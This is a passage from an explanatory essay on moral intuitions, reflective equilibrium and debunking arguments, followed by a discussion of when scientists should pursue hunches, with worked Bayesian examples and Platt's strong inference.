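1. its terms are clear and precise;
2. it still seems self-evident after careful reflection;
3. it is consistent with the other claims that the person accepts as self-evident; and
4. no equally competent judge denies it.

Sidgwick thought a claim that passed all four tests would be as certain as people can hope for. He insisted on reflection because people easily mistake strong feelings, or opinions they have heard many times, for intuitions. Most people see what is polite as quickly and clearly as they see what is right, and it takes some thought to notice that politeness ultimately depends on custom.

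Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, points out that if the reflection test could establish that a claim is self-evident, the other tests would be unnecessary. Hurka suggests that reflection establishes only that the claim really does seem self-evident to the person, which people can be wrong about.

Sidgwick's best example is the rule that people ought to keep their promises. He thought it simpler and more definite than most rules of everyday morality, so it should pass examination if any of them could.

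*Clarity.* The rule leaves open which promises are binding. Some of the missing details are harmless because everyone can agree on them, much as people who have never defined a circle accept the definition when they hear it. For example, both sides must have understood the promise in the same way, and the person who received it can cancel it. But the rule also leaves open whether a promise binds someone who made it under threat or because of a lie, or whom keeping it would now burden far more than it would benefit anyone else.

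On reflection, Sidgwick concluded that people are confident of the unqualified rule only because they have not thought about such cases. He also came to think that breaking a promise is wrong because it disappoints expectations the speaker deliberately raised. The duty then seems to depend on how much harm the disappointment does, so the rule looks like a consequence of something more basic.

One way to examine intuitions used as starting points is to check whether they are consistent. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend and, on the way, comes across badly injured accident victims. If people ought always to keep their promises and always to help those in grave danger, this person ought to do two incompatible things.

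Almost everyone accepts the rule when it is stated vaguely, but once someone spells out the exceptions, conscientious people disagree about nearly all the difficult ones.

The rule therefore fails, and Sidgwick thought the other rules of common-sense morality fail in much the same way. Hurka replies that Sidgwick tested the wrong version. W. D. Ross, a philosopher of the next generation, held that a promise creates a *prima facie duty*, which counts in favour of an action but which a stronger duty can outweigh. On this reading, the claim is only that having promised to do something is a reason to do it.

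This weaker claim does much better. The promise gives the person a reason to meet the friend, the accident gives them a stronger reason to stop, and the two reasons don't contradict each other. The promise still counts, since the person may owe the friend compensation afterwards. People who disagree about promises made under threat can agree that ordinary promises matter. The result of reflection is less clear, because Sidgwick could still say that the reason to keep a promise comes entirely from the harm of disappointing people. Ross would answer with a case in which someone has promised to help a friend move house but could do very slightly more good by doing something else. If they should still help the friend, the promise matters in its own right. The weaker claim is still vague in borderline cases, and people can no longer use it to decide what to do when duties conflict.

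Sidgwick found it self-evident that one person's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", and that a rational being ought to aim at good generally. He used these principles to argue for consequentialism, the view that the right action is always the one with the best consequences. Hurka objects that they have the same weakness as the rule about promises. Most people will agree that they have *some* reason to promote everyone's good, but this does not imply consequentialism. The stronger claim that nothing else matters does imply it, but many people reject that claim.

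### Reflective equilibrium

When two claims conflict, the consistency test shows that something is wrong but not which claim to give up. Nelson Goodman suggested a way to decide, which the encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)* quotes from his discussion of logic. He said people should amend a rule of inference if it leads to a conclusion they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Rules and inferences justify each other, and Goodman called this circle virtuous.

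John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which someone's principles and judgements about cases fit each other after adjustments on both sides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls wanted people to begin with *considered judgements*, which they make when they are reasonably well informed, are not upset or frightened, and have nothing to gain from the answer. Rawls thought Sidgwick had already worked this way, but Peter Singer read Sidgwick as building on self-evident principles. *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* (Skelton, 2010) examines this dispute.

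A small example shows how the adjustments go. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, discusses the first three of these claims, which come from arguments by Singer and Peter Unger about famine relief. Adding the fourth makes the set strictly inconsistent:

- **Pond:** It is seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to avoid muddying one's clothes.
- **Famine:** It is not seriously wrong to give nothing to famine relief.
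- **Visibility:** How conspicuous someone's suffering is makes no difference to the duty to help them.
- **No other difference:** Nothing else that matters morally distinguishes the pond from the famine.

At least one of these claims is false. Hardly anyone would give up Pond. To test Visibility, someone might imagine that a hedge hides the child and a passer-by tells them what is happening. Walking on seems just as bad, so they keep Visibility too.

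They might then look for another difference between saving the drowning child and giving to famine relief. One difference is that many other people could give to famine relief. This doesn't seem to matter, because it would still seem wrong to join a dozen adults standing around the pond doing nothing. Another is that drowning children are rare, while famine relief could use up a person's whole income. To test whether this matters, they can imagine coming across a new drowning child every few minutes for the rest of their life. It then seems less clear that stopping to rest would always be wrong.

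So they give up No Other Difference, because the total sacrifice now seems to matter. But past sacrifice cannot excuse someone who has given nothing, so they also replace Famine with a narrower claim, that it is not seriously wrong to stop giving after giving a great deal. Their new principle is that people must prevent deaths when the total sacrifice, including what they have already given, is small.

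Unger describes a case that threatens this principle too, in which someone who has already given away most of their income walks past the pond. It still seems seriously wrong for them to leave the child there. Singer and Unger conclude that this person must also keep giving to famine relief. Huemer notes that a sceptic could suspend judgement instead, since it is hardly obvious that failing to give away nearly everything is comparable to murder. People using this method should keep looking for a principle or judgement they are willing to change, but they may not find one.

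So far the example has mostly compared cases. In what Rawls called *narrow* reflective equilibrium, someone finds principles that match their initial judgements and changes those judgements only slightly. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, which he preferred, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and theories about other subjects. For example, they might read psychological research on why visible suffering moves people more than suffering they only hear about.

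Most philosophers take reflective equilibrium to be a form of coherentism. Jeff McMahan, in *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics*, recommends the method but objects to this interpretation, because it would let people abandon any conviction if doing so made the rest fit together better. On his view, people discover deep moral principles through their intuitions about cases, but the principles justify the intuitions.

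### Does it only tidy up prejudices?

Richard Brandt objected that a person's confidence in a moral belief is no reason to give the belief any credence. Someone who starts with prejudices and makes them consistent still has prejudices. For example, a slave owner who feels sure that slavery is acceptable could find principles that fit this judgement.

Rawls's advice to discard hesitant judgements may remove the ones most likely to correct a person's other judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with far-right views who feels a faint, uncertain pull towards equality. If they follow Rawls's advice, they discard that pull and keep the far-right views they are confident in.

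Defenders reply that the objection applies to narrow reflective equilibrium. In the wide version, the slave owner has to consider arguments against slavery, the evidence about the people he has enslaved, and the fact that he profits from his opinion. He might still refuse to change his mind. But a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism could also follow the steps of research and learn nothing, and we would blame the scientist, not the methods of science. The reply shows that the method can remove prejudices, but not how often it does.

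Computer models provide a little evidence about how far the method moves people. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, simulated 11,250 setups in which a set of commitments and a theory adjust to each other. The model scores each result on how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how faithful the final commitments are to the original ones. Freivogel compared the model with two deliberately conservative procedures, one that finds the smallest set of axioms behind the initial commitments and one that drops commitments at random when they are inconsistent. The model did better than these procedures, but only under some weightings of the three scores, generally those that put a lot of weight on the theory. So someone who cares mainly about staying faithful to their first opinions may well end up just tidying them. The simulations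 also cannot show whether the changes bring anyone closer to the truth.

Reflective equilibrium also does not lead everyone to the same views. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, found that a model of the method increased agreement but did not produce a unique result. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, guaranteed that every individual in their model would reach an equilibrium, but still found it surprisingly hard to get a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. T. M. Scanlon advises people who end up with different views to go back and find where they diverged, and to ask at each step who made the better decision.

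### Debunking arguments

We can also examine an intuition by asking where it came from. A *debunking argument* traces an intuition to a cause that has nothing to do with whether it is true. If the argument works, it provides an undercutting defeater, like learning that a red lamp is shining on an object that looks red. Huemer's example is the intuition that incest is wrong. If someone learned that evolution or their upbringing had produced this intuition regardless of the moral facts, they would have a reason not to rely on it, but what they learned would not be evidence that incest is permissible.

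Gilbert Harman gave an influential argument of this kind in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has just passed through. The proton helps explain why the physicist thinks this. Someone else sees children set fire to a cat and thinks that this is wrong. Harman argued that explaining this second thought requires mentioning what the children did and the observer's upbringing and psychology, but does not seem to require assuming that the act really is wrong. If so, the observer's reaction is not evidence of a moral fact in the way that the physicist's is evidence of a proton.

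Sharon Street's 2006 version uses evolution to argue against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Huemer explains why evolution threatens moral intuitions more than eyesight. Accurate beliefs about where predators are help an animal avoid them. But an animal that cares most about its own offspring will leave more descendants whether or not its offspring really matter most. Natural selection therefore favours accurate beliefs about predators but has no similar tendency to favour accurate values. Street adds that reflection cannot correct this problem, because people can assess some of their values only by relying on other values, which she compares to "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

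Huemer replies that unreliable sources can still lead to a reliable conclusion. Suppose a detective interviews six witnesses to a robbery separately. Two report the same licence plate number, and the other four each report a different one. Most witnesses are wrong, but the number two of them gave is very probably right. If the witnesses were picking six-character plates at random, the chance of two picking the same wrong one would be about one in 145 million. In the same way, true moral intuitions might stand out because they fit together, while the false ones err in different ways.

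But as with any agreement, this works only if the errors are not shared, and evolution may have pushed everyone's intuitions in the same direction. Huemer accepts that such biases have a direction, and argues that we can therefore work out which intuitions they affect. Evolution might explain why people favour their own children, but it is much less clear how it could explain an intuition that favours nobody in particular.

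Bedke reports that philosophers also disagree about which premise a debunking argument should use. One option is that people would have had the same moral beliefs even if those beliefs had been false. But many realists think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, and it is hard to say what people would have believed if needless suffering had been good. Another option is that moral facts do not cause anyone's intuitions. This premise threatens mathematical knowledge too, since numbers do not cause anything either, and most philosophers no longer think that knowing a fact requires being causally affected by it.

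Sidgwick replied early on that no theory of the origins of moral beliefs had shown that the causes of his axioms tended to make them false. Street can accept this, because she only needs to show that the causes had no tendency to make people's beliefs true. Someone who forms a belief by tossing a coin should not trust it, even though coin tosses have no tendency to produce false beliefs.

### The footbridge case

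The best-known debunking argument about a particular intuition concerns two imaginary cases. In *switch*, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In *footbridge*, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which will kill him. People tend to approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the man, although each action kills one person and saves five.

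Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged cases like these. According to Bedke, areas associated with emotion were more active in people who judged pushing the man wrong, and areas associated with deliberate thought were more active in people who judged it right. In a later experiment, people who approved of pushing took longer to respond when they had to do another mental task at the same time.

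Singer and Greene used these findings to argue that the intuition against pushing is unreliable. Singer's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People object to pushing the man because killing someone at close quarters provokes an emotional response that flipping a switch does not.
2. This response evolved because our ancestors faced violence at close quarters for a very long time, while killing people by diverting trolleys has been possible only for a century or two.
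3. It makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago.
4. So the difference in people's reactions is no reason to think that pushing is worse.

Selim Berker replies that the brain scans contribute very little to the argument. The third premise is a moral claim, and people accept it because they find it intuitive. Someone who uses it to debunk one moral intuition therefore has to trust another. It may be reasonable to trust the intuition about the million years more than the one about the bridge, so the objection is not fatal. But neuroscience alone cannot settle the matter.

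A defender can also question the first premise. Perhaps people object because pushing the man uses him as a tool, whereas the person on the side track just happens to be there. Bedke describes a third case, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the man onto the track. This case could help separate the two explanations. If people object to it as strongly as to pushing, physical contact does not explain their reaction. If they object much less, the debunkers have a stronger case.

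The argument also needs a limit, because evolution is presumably part of why people care about saving five lives, too, and Singer does not want to give that up. He needs a reason to think that concern for the greater number survives the kind of scrutiny he applies to the footbridge intuition.

Singer then criticised reflective equilibrium for relying on such judgements. Its defenders answered that anyone who found his argument convincing could use it to revise their judgement about the bridge. Singer thought that a method flexible enough to accommodate every criticism was "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely accepts the description but points out that the method still rules out deciding in advance that some class of considered judgements is beyond question or does not count.

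### Which ethical intuitions deserve more trust

Huemer thinks debunking arguments should make people selective about which intuitions they trust rather than sceptical of them all. He recommends looking for a large body of intuitions that fit together and giving little weight to those peculiar to one culture. He also recommends distrusting intuitions that favour oneself, or that favour behaviour likely to have helped one's ancestors reproduce. On these grounds he thinks people should reject most of conventional sexual morality, apart from what follows from general principles of benevolence and respect.

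The errors an intuition is open to also depend on how general it is. Intuitions about particular cases are especially open to emotional and cultural bias. Very general principles are less so, but people often accept them after thinking only of typical examples. For instance, the principle that an effect would not have happened without its cause sounds right, but it fails when two assassins fire at the same man and the first bullet to arrive kills him. That shot caused his death, but the other bullet would have killed him anyway. Intermediate rules such as "adultery is wrong" are open to both kinds of error.

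Huemer is most confident in what he calls *formal* intuitions, which limit how moral judgements can fit together but don't imply that anything in particular is good or bad. One example is that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. It is hard to see how self-interest or upbringing could have produced this intuition. And when philosophers offer apparent counterexamples, people tend to call them paradoxes instead of giving up the principle at once, the way they give up the principle about causes.

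Even formal intuitions can challenge common sense. Many people think some ways of harming one person are wrong even when they bring a slightly greater benefit to someone else. Huemer imagines two actions of this kind. One takes one unit of well-being from Ann and gives two to Bob, and the other takes one from Bob and gives two to Ann. Each action seems wrong, but if someone does both, Ann and Bob each end up one unit better off. So it seems we must either revise the view about harm or reject another of Huemer's formal principles, that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both.

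But this principle may itself be an overgeneralisation. It is wrong for a surgeon to only cut a patient open, or to only put a patient under anaesthetic, but it may be right to do both. Huemer also gives a more careful version, on which the second action must be wrong *given that* the person does the first. This version avoids the surgeon counterexample, but under it the case of Ann and Bob may not be a problem for common sense. A defender of common sense can say that once someone has taken a unit from Ann, the second action is no longer wrong, because it more than makes up for her loss. Huemer mentions a response of this kind and leaves the question open.

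McMahan would put less trust in general principles. He thinks nobody should be confident of a moral principle before seeing what it implies about particular cases, unless the principle is purely formal, such as "treat like cases alike". He has also noticed that his students, who come from many cultures, mostly agree about cases and disagree more about theory, though he says this is only anecdotal.

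### Predictors and normative expressions

All of this assumes that it makes sense to ask whether a moral intuition is reliable. *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that sometimes it does not. People use some intuitions as *predictors*. If a chess player feels that White has the better position, it makes sense to ask how good the player is, because the feeling is strong evidence from a grandmaster but not from a beginner. But sometimes people use an intuition only to express how *normatively compelling* they find something, meaning how strongly it strikes them as something they ought to do or think. According to the post, asking whether such an intuition is reliable is a category error. It would be bizarre, for example, to tell someone to distrust the law of non-contradiction because they have no experience of worlds with a different logic.

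Predictors are close to hunches, and normative expressions are close to starting points. The same words can serve as either. Someone who calls it counterintuitive to push the man off the footbridge might mean that their reaction is evidence of a deeper difference from the switch case that they cannot yet describe. This is a prediction, and the post accepts that Singer's and Greene's arguments plausibly debunk it. Or they might mean that pushing him is wrong whether or not there is a deeper difference. They might also mean that they expect this judgement to survive in reflective equilibrium alongside their other judgements.

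The post treats the Pareto principle the same way. The principle is that if one option is better for somebody than another, and at least as good for everybody else, then it is better overall. A person who finds this intuitive might be predicting that they would agree with the principle in every particular case they considered. That prediction seems reasonable if they understand the principle, and they can check it by going through cases. But they might instead find the principle compelling in its own right, and the post's writer suspects that this is what people usually mean.

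The distinction is useful for judging when evidence about an intuition's record would be relevant, but not for deciding which normative expressions to accept. The writer sympathises with someone who accepts Pareto without any deeper reason, but not with someone who accepts the footbridge judgement in the same way, on the grounds that no deeper reason supports it. Neither person offers a deeper reason, so the relevant difference must lie elsewhere. Huemer's rules could supply it, because Pareto does not favour anyone in particular and is unlikely to be a product of emotion.

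A moral realist can resist the claim about a category error. If pushing the man is wrong regardless of how anyone feels about it, then someone who believes it is wrong because that seems compelling is treating their intuition as a sign of an independent fact. They can then ask how often such intuitions are right, just as they could with the chess player's. The post concedes this in a footnote, saying that for realists, expressing a normative attitude amounts to predicting the normative truth, and that the category error concerns only *empirical* prediction. For a realist, the difference between the chess player and the moral philosopher is that the chess player's intuitions can be checked against the results of games. Nobody can keep a similar record for moral intuitions, so realists have to judge their reliability indirectly, by looking at what might have caused them and how well they fit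 together.

People who reject realism can accept more of the post's argument, but they should use it carefully, because a slave owner could also say that he was only expressing what he found compelling and that it made no sense to ask whether his intuition was reliable. His critics could still ask him to state his principle precisely, to apply it to himself, and to consider whether he would find it as compelling if he did not profit from it.

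## When a hunch is worth following and how much it counts

A detective in Herok's *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics* (2023) has a strong intuition that a suspect committed the crime, but she has no idea why she has it. She follows it up and finds fingerprints, DNA, camera footage and a witness. In a second version, she doesn't trust the intuition but investigates the suspect anyway, and again finds evidence.

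The second detective may be acting reasonably, perhaps because she has no better lead and can check this one in an afternoon. Whether to investigate a hunch is a separate question from how far to believe it in the meantime. People who confuse the two tend either to drop ideas that deserve a test or to believe ideas because they have worked on them for a long time.

### Abduction and the economy of research

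The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the word *abduction* for the step from a surprising fact to an idea that would explain it. In his later work, the reasoning is roughly that if the idea were true, the surprising fact would be expected, so there is reason to suspect that the idea is true. For example, a newborn who fed well yesterday is limp today and won't feed. An infection would explain this, so a nurse has reason to suspect one.

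Several other conditions would explain it too, so the nurse is not yet justified in believing there is an infection. In *On the Justification of Abduction*, a memoir he outlined for a 1902 grant application, Peirce wrote that abduction "only concludes interrogatively", meaning that it ends in a question. But people can ask far more questions than they have time to answer, and Peirce thought idle questions did harm, so he needed some account of which ones to take up.

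Peirce's model was the card game whist. With three rounds of a hand left, the player about to lead doesn't know who holds which cards. She knows that one particular lead will save her if the cards lie a certain way, and that otherwise nothing will. So she should play as if they lie that way. Peirce says the same of a general who can win a battle only by taking a certain position at once, and adds that logic requires the general to believe wholeheartedly that his men can take it.

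That last step goes too far. The cards are no more likely to lie well because the player needs them to, and a spectator betting on the hand should give the usual odds. Peirce took that step because he thought all belief is belief for the purposes of conduct. Anyone who separates the question of what to do from the question of what to believe can accept his advice about which card to lead without becoming more confident that it will win.

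In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce called economy, "of money, time, thought, and energy", the leading consideration in abduction. For him, an idea's likelihood matters only because it affects that economy. If a man claimed that he could turn lead into gold, Peirce would reply that he himself didn't have time to make gold.

Peirce recommended preferring a hypothesis that is easy to refute if it is false, even when other considerations count fairly heavily against it. A nurse who thinks infection is the most likely explanation for a limp newborn might still check the baby's blood sugar first, because a heel prick gives an answer almost at once. Peirce also recommended breaking complicated hypotheses into simple questions. Someone who wants a formula for how one quantity depends on another should ask whether the first grows without limit as the second does, before trying to estimate every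 term. He advised against spending time on questions where facts are scarce and nobody can gather more.

### When the less likely idea is the better one to test

Suppose a research group can afford to test only one of two ideas. Each test costs 3 units, and the group measures benefits in the same units. The first idea has a 10 percent chance of being true and would be worth 50 if it were. The second has a 60 percent chance and would be worth 8. The expected value of each test is the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost:

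- First idea: 0.10 × 50 − 3 = 2
- Second idea: 0.60 × 8 − 3 = 1.8

The group does better on average by testing the first idea, even though it will probably fail and the second is six times as likely to be true.

The margin is small. The two tests would be equally good if the first idea had a 9.6 percent chance of being true instead of 10, and nobody can estimate a new idea's chances that precisely. The calculation also gives no value to what a group learns when an idea fails. If ruling an idea out is worth 1 unit, the first test gains 0.9 and the second only 0.4, because the first idea is more likely to be false.

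The right choice also depends on who is choosing. In *The rationality of scientific reasoning in the context of pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer propose that pursuing something is rational for someone if it serves a given set of goals, and they point out that the person, the object and the goals can all vary. A doctoral student who needs a result this year may sensibly choose the second idea, because the first would leave them with nothing nine times out of ten. A foundation that funds a hundred such projects can reasonably back ideas like the first.

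When many people work on the same problem, it also matters how much one more person would add. Palmira's *Rational Hypothesis* describes models by Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens in which each new researcher on a project raises its chance of success by less than the one before. The twentieth person to join the favoured project might raise its chance by half a percentage point, while the first to join a neglected rival might raise that project's chance by five points. So a scientist can agree with everyone else about which theory is probably true and still do more good by working on another.

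### Pursuit without belief

In 1978, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished the *context of acceptance*, in which scientists ask whether the evidence justifies believing a theory, from the *context of pursuit*, in which they ask whether the theory is worth working on.

In *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, Fleisher (2022) illustrates the difference with stomach ulcers. In 1980 doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers, often because of stress. Treatments based on this theory worked reasonably well, and a landmark 1954 study suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had some promising results pointing to bacteria, but the evidence as a whole was against them. They pursued the idea anyway, were right about many ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize.

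Philosophers naturally choose examples like this in which the unpopular theory turned out to be true. Many people must have pursued unpopular theories that turned out to be false, and some of them were just as reasonable as Marshall and Warren. Fleisher's explanation doesn't depend on whether the theory turns out to be true. He argues that some features of a theory are reasons to work on it without being much evidence that it is true. One is testability. Most testable theories are false, so testability hardly makes a theory more probable, but scientists will learn something from the test either way. Another is a good analogy with something better understood, as when physicists pictured the atoms of a gas as billiard balls. The analogy suggests new predictions, which are useful even if they fail.

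Peirce thought that an investigator in Marshall's position needs a double state of mind about their own theory. As a representative of science, they can wait five centuries for a verdict, but they also have a laboratory and must decide what to do tomorrow morning. They need enough devotion to the theory to do the experiment justice, and enough scepticism to expose a "darling theory" to it. His example was Dmitri Mendeleev, who drew up a rough table of the elements and then risked it by describing in detail three elements that nobody had yet found.

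Palmira treats this mixture as a distinct attitude called *hypothesis*. People who hold a hypothesis lean towards a claim and use it to direct their inquiry, but they don't regard the question as settled. In Palmira's example, Sophie thinks there is a real difference between knowledge that depends on experience and knowledge that doesn't. She knows that about half of her colleagues disagree and that her evidence doesn't justify a firm belief, but she can still organise her work around her view.

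Palmira defends this partly with psychology. People argue more effectively for views they hold than for views they are only considering, and in some experiments groups with real disagreements did better than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. But the same habits produce confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already thinks. Palmira accepts some of this bias as a drawback of efficient reasoning, since people can't feasibly get rid of it. That is reasonable in a field where opponents look for each other's mistakes, but less so for someone working alone, who has the same bias and benefits much less from these habits.

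Palmira thinks favouring a hypothesis can be irrational even if it happens to advance the inquiry. Suppose Luke favours one answer because the papers defending it have prettier graphs, and Lucy favours another because she is generally good at noticing which answers have some merit. Even if both attitudes turn out to help, only Lucy's is rational, because a habit of following pretty graphs usually wouldn't help.

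Fleisher, in *Rational Endorsement*, describes an attitude that requires even less confidence. Ellie studies a brilliantly coloured moth from Madagascar. Most entomologists think the colours warn predators that the moth is poisonous, and Ellie thinks so too. But hardly anyone is working on a rival idea, that the moths use the colours to signal to each other, so she takes it up and defends it. Fleisher calls her attitude *endorsement*. On his definition, someone endorses a claim in a field of research only if, within that field, they:

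1. are disposed to assert it or otherwise express commitment to it;
2. take themselves to be obliged to defend it;
3. use it as a premise in further reasoning;
4. shape their research partly around it;
5. stay committed to it when they meet objections;
6. do not know that it is false; and
7. aim to promote healthy inquiry by endorsing it.

It would be irrational to believe a theory while thinking it more likely false than true, but Ellie can endorse the signalling theory while thinking this. She could not hold it as a hypothesis, as Palmira does, because she leans towards thinking it false. Someone who follows their own hunch will usually have a hypothesis, whereas someone who works on another person's hunch may only endorse it.

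The first condition carries a risk. Ellie sometimes asserts that the signalling theory is true, and outsiders may not realise that she doesn't believe it. A similar difficulty arises in research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In the discussion below *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, Ngo (2022) says it can be hard to distinguish researchers who claim an insight that could solve the problem from those who mean only that "this direction is the best thing I've got". Another researcher, Adam Shimi, objected that if people had to show a compelling insight first, they would abandon mistaken ideas that might have led to something better. Researchers can meet both concerns by saying which of the two they mean. Ellie could tell a journalist, for example, that the signalling theory deserves more work and is probably wrong.

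### How far a hunch should raise confidence

*Bayes' rule* tells someone how to change their credence, which is their confidence in a claim given as a probability, when they learn something new. It is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 5 percent means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is then:

odds after the hunch = odds before the hunch × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often a sign, here the hunch, occurs when a claim is true than when it is false.

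Suppose about 5 percent of the new reactions a chemist considers will work. She has a hunch in favor of 60 percent of the reactions that will work and 20 percent of those that won't. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20, or 3, so a hunch raises the odds that a reaction will work from 1:19 to 3:19. That is a probability of 3/22, or about 14 percent.

Whole numbers make it easier to see why the answer is so low. Out of 1,000 reactions, 50 will work, and the chemist has the feeling for 30 of them. The other 950 won't work, and she has the feeling for 190 of those. So she is right in 30 of the 220 cases where she has the feeling. Her hunches are worth having, because a reaction she has the feeling for is nearly three times as likely to work as the average one, but about six in seven of her hunches are wrong.

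She has the feeling for 60 percent of the reactions that work, but that doesn't mean this reaction has a 60 percent chance of working. Even a strong feeling may not be evidence. If she felt just as sure of 60 percent of the reactions that fail, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and she would learn nothing from the feeling. She also learns something when she doesn't have the feeling, because the ratio is then 40 ÷ 80 and the probability falls from 5 percent to about 2.6.

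A hunch can make an idea worth testing even if the idea remains improbable. Suppose a successful reaction is worth 50 units to a chemist and a test costs 3. If the chance of success is 5 percent, testing loses half a unit on average. If a hunch raises the chance to 14 percent, testing gains about 4 units on average. The chemist should then run the test, even though it will probably fail.

She could learn her likelihood ratio only by recording her hunches and how they turned out. Without a record, she can try several values and see whether her decision changes. If the ratio were 1.5, the probability would rise to about 7 percent, and the test would still be barely worth running.

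### Counting the same reasons twice

Suppose the chemist now works out that her hunch came only from the new compound's resemblance to two others that reacted well. She looks through old results and finds that such a resemblance is three times as common among reactions that work as among those that don't. She should count this evidence only once, because the hunch rests entirely on the resemblance. Multiplying the odds by 3 for the hunch and by 3 again for the resemblance would count it twice, giving odds of 9 to 19, or about 32 percent.

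The correct answer is still about 14 percent. The hunch was evidence only because it indicated that something like the resemblance was there. Once she knows about the resemblance, she would expect to have the hunch whether or not the reaction works, so having it gives her no further evidence.

People can often state only some of their reasons for a hunch. Suppose that, among compounds with the resemblance, the chemist has the hunch for 90 percent of those that work and 75 percent of those that don't. She must be picking up something else. The hunch then has a remaining likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 75, or 1.2, so she should multiply her initial odds by 3 for the resemblance and by 1.2 for the hunch, which gives a probability of about 16 percent.

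Finding the reason can also lower her confidence. If she realises that her hunch came only from the compound's resemblance to an attractive drawing in a textbook, she should go back to 5 percent. She also shouldn't count a colleague's hunch as a second piece of evidence if the colleague learned chemistry from the same teacher and noticed the same resemblance.

### The detective in court

Herok's detective treats her intuition as a sign that some places hold evidence and others don't hold much. She knows it is worthless in court. Herok accepts that in the first version of the story the intuition may be evidence for *her*, but calls it non-public evidence, which nobody could reasonably offer at a trial. Herok uses the comparison to argue that philosophers don't offer intuitions as public evidence either.

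Bayes' rule helps explain why courts can reasonably exclude a detective's intuition that a defendant is guilty. The jurors don't know how often the detective has such feelings about innocent people, so they can't give the feeling a likelihood ratio. And if the feeling came from something in the case file, the jurors may see that evidence for themselves and count it twice.

Fingerprints are just as good as evidence whatever led a detective to look for them. But a hunch can distort a case if she investigates only one suspect and keeps searching until she finds something. The jury then needs to know how many places she searched and what she failed to find.

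The moral philosopher R. M. Hare gave ordinary moral opinions a role like that of the detective's intuition. In a passage Herok quotes, Hare says these opinions prove nothing but still deserve respect: "They do not supply an argument, but they make us look for one." In one of his examples, taken from Plato, almost everyone agrees that a person shouldn't return borrowed weapons to a friend who has gone mad. Hare treats this agreement as a reason to ask why returning them would be wrong, but the answer can't rely on the agreement itself.

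Hare's position raises a difficulty. If philosophers who look for arguments behind common opinions tend to find good ones, then the fact that an opinion is common is at least weak evidence for it. If they don't, it is unclear why they should look there first. Herok answers that people are naturally more curious about what they already believe. That explains why they look there, but it gives them no reason to expect good arguments.

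### The hunch-following thesis

Scientists can't test every hypothesis, so they have to choose which ones to pursue. According to the *hunch-following thesis*, they tend to give priority to the hypotheses that their intuitions favour. They may not be able to say why an idea attracts them, but the choice isn't random, because years of training have shaped their intuitions.

Most of the support for the thesis comes from what scientists say about themselves. For example, the physicist Carlo Rovelli told New Humanist that he meets a student every morning to discuss things they think they know without knowing where the ideas came from. He also described science as "the simultaneous triumph of intuition and the active limiting of intuition".

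If the thesis is right, scientists may reject counterintuitive ideas too quickly and hold on to attractive ones that are hard to test. They may also overrate their own intuition. Suppose the chemist tests only the 220 reactions she has a good feeling about. She finds 30 that work and misses the 20 that would have worked among the other 780. All her discoveries will have begun with a hunch, but that would be true even if her hunches were useless, because she never tested anything else.

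If everyone in a field has had the same training, they may all neglect the same 20 reactions. One remedy is to spend a small part of the budget on ideas that nobody finds attractive. Only about 2.6 percent of those reactions work, so this is usually an inefficient way to make discoveries, but it is the only way for the chemist to find out whether her feeling is any guide. Another is to encourage people like Ellie, who will work on a theory they don't find especially convincing.

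### Deciding in advance what would refute it

Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, suggests a question for anyone who proposes a scientific explanation: "But sir, what experiment could disprove your hypothesis?" The best time to answer is before seeing any results. Platt tells a story, possibly invented, about a chemistry professor who explained to a class why a certain bond was longer in one compound than in another. A student pointed out that it was shorter according to the table. The professor replied that this was easy to understand too, and gave a different reason.

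The professor's theory could accommodate either result, so neither result was evidence for it. A useful test has a result that is much more likely if the hunch is true than if it is false. Suppose the chemist, now at 14 percent, runs a small trial that 90 percent of workable reactions would pass and 10 percent of unworkable ones would. Her credence should rise to about 59 percent if the reaction passes and fall to about 2 percent if it fails. If she writes these numbers down beforehand, it will be harder for her to decide afterwards that the trial was unfair. People often don't look for refutations unless something prompts them to.

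Peirce similarly advised investigators to work out the most surprising observable consequence of a hypothesis and test it by experiment the next morning. A surprising prediction would probably fail if the hypothesis were false, so its success is stronger evidence for it.

### Testing rivals

Platt borrowed another precaution from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who thought that scientists become attached to a single explanation, as parents do to a child, and then press the facts to fit it. Chamberlin's remedy was to keep several working hypotheses at once, which "divides the affections".

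Platt combined this with a procedure he called *strong inference*:

1. Devise several alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise an experiment whose possible results would each rule out one or more of them, as nearly as possible.
3. Carry it out so as to get a clear result.
4. Repeat the procedure with more detailed versions of whatever remains.

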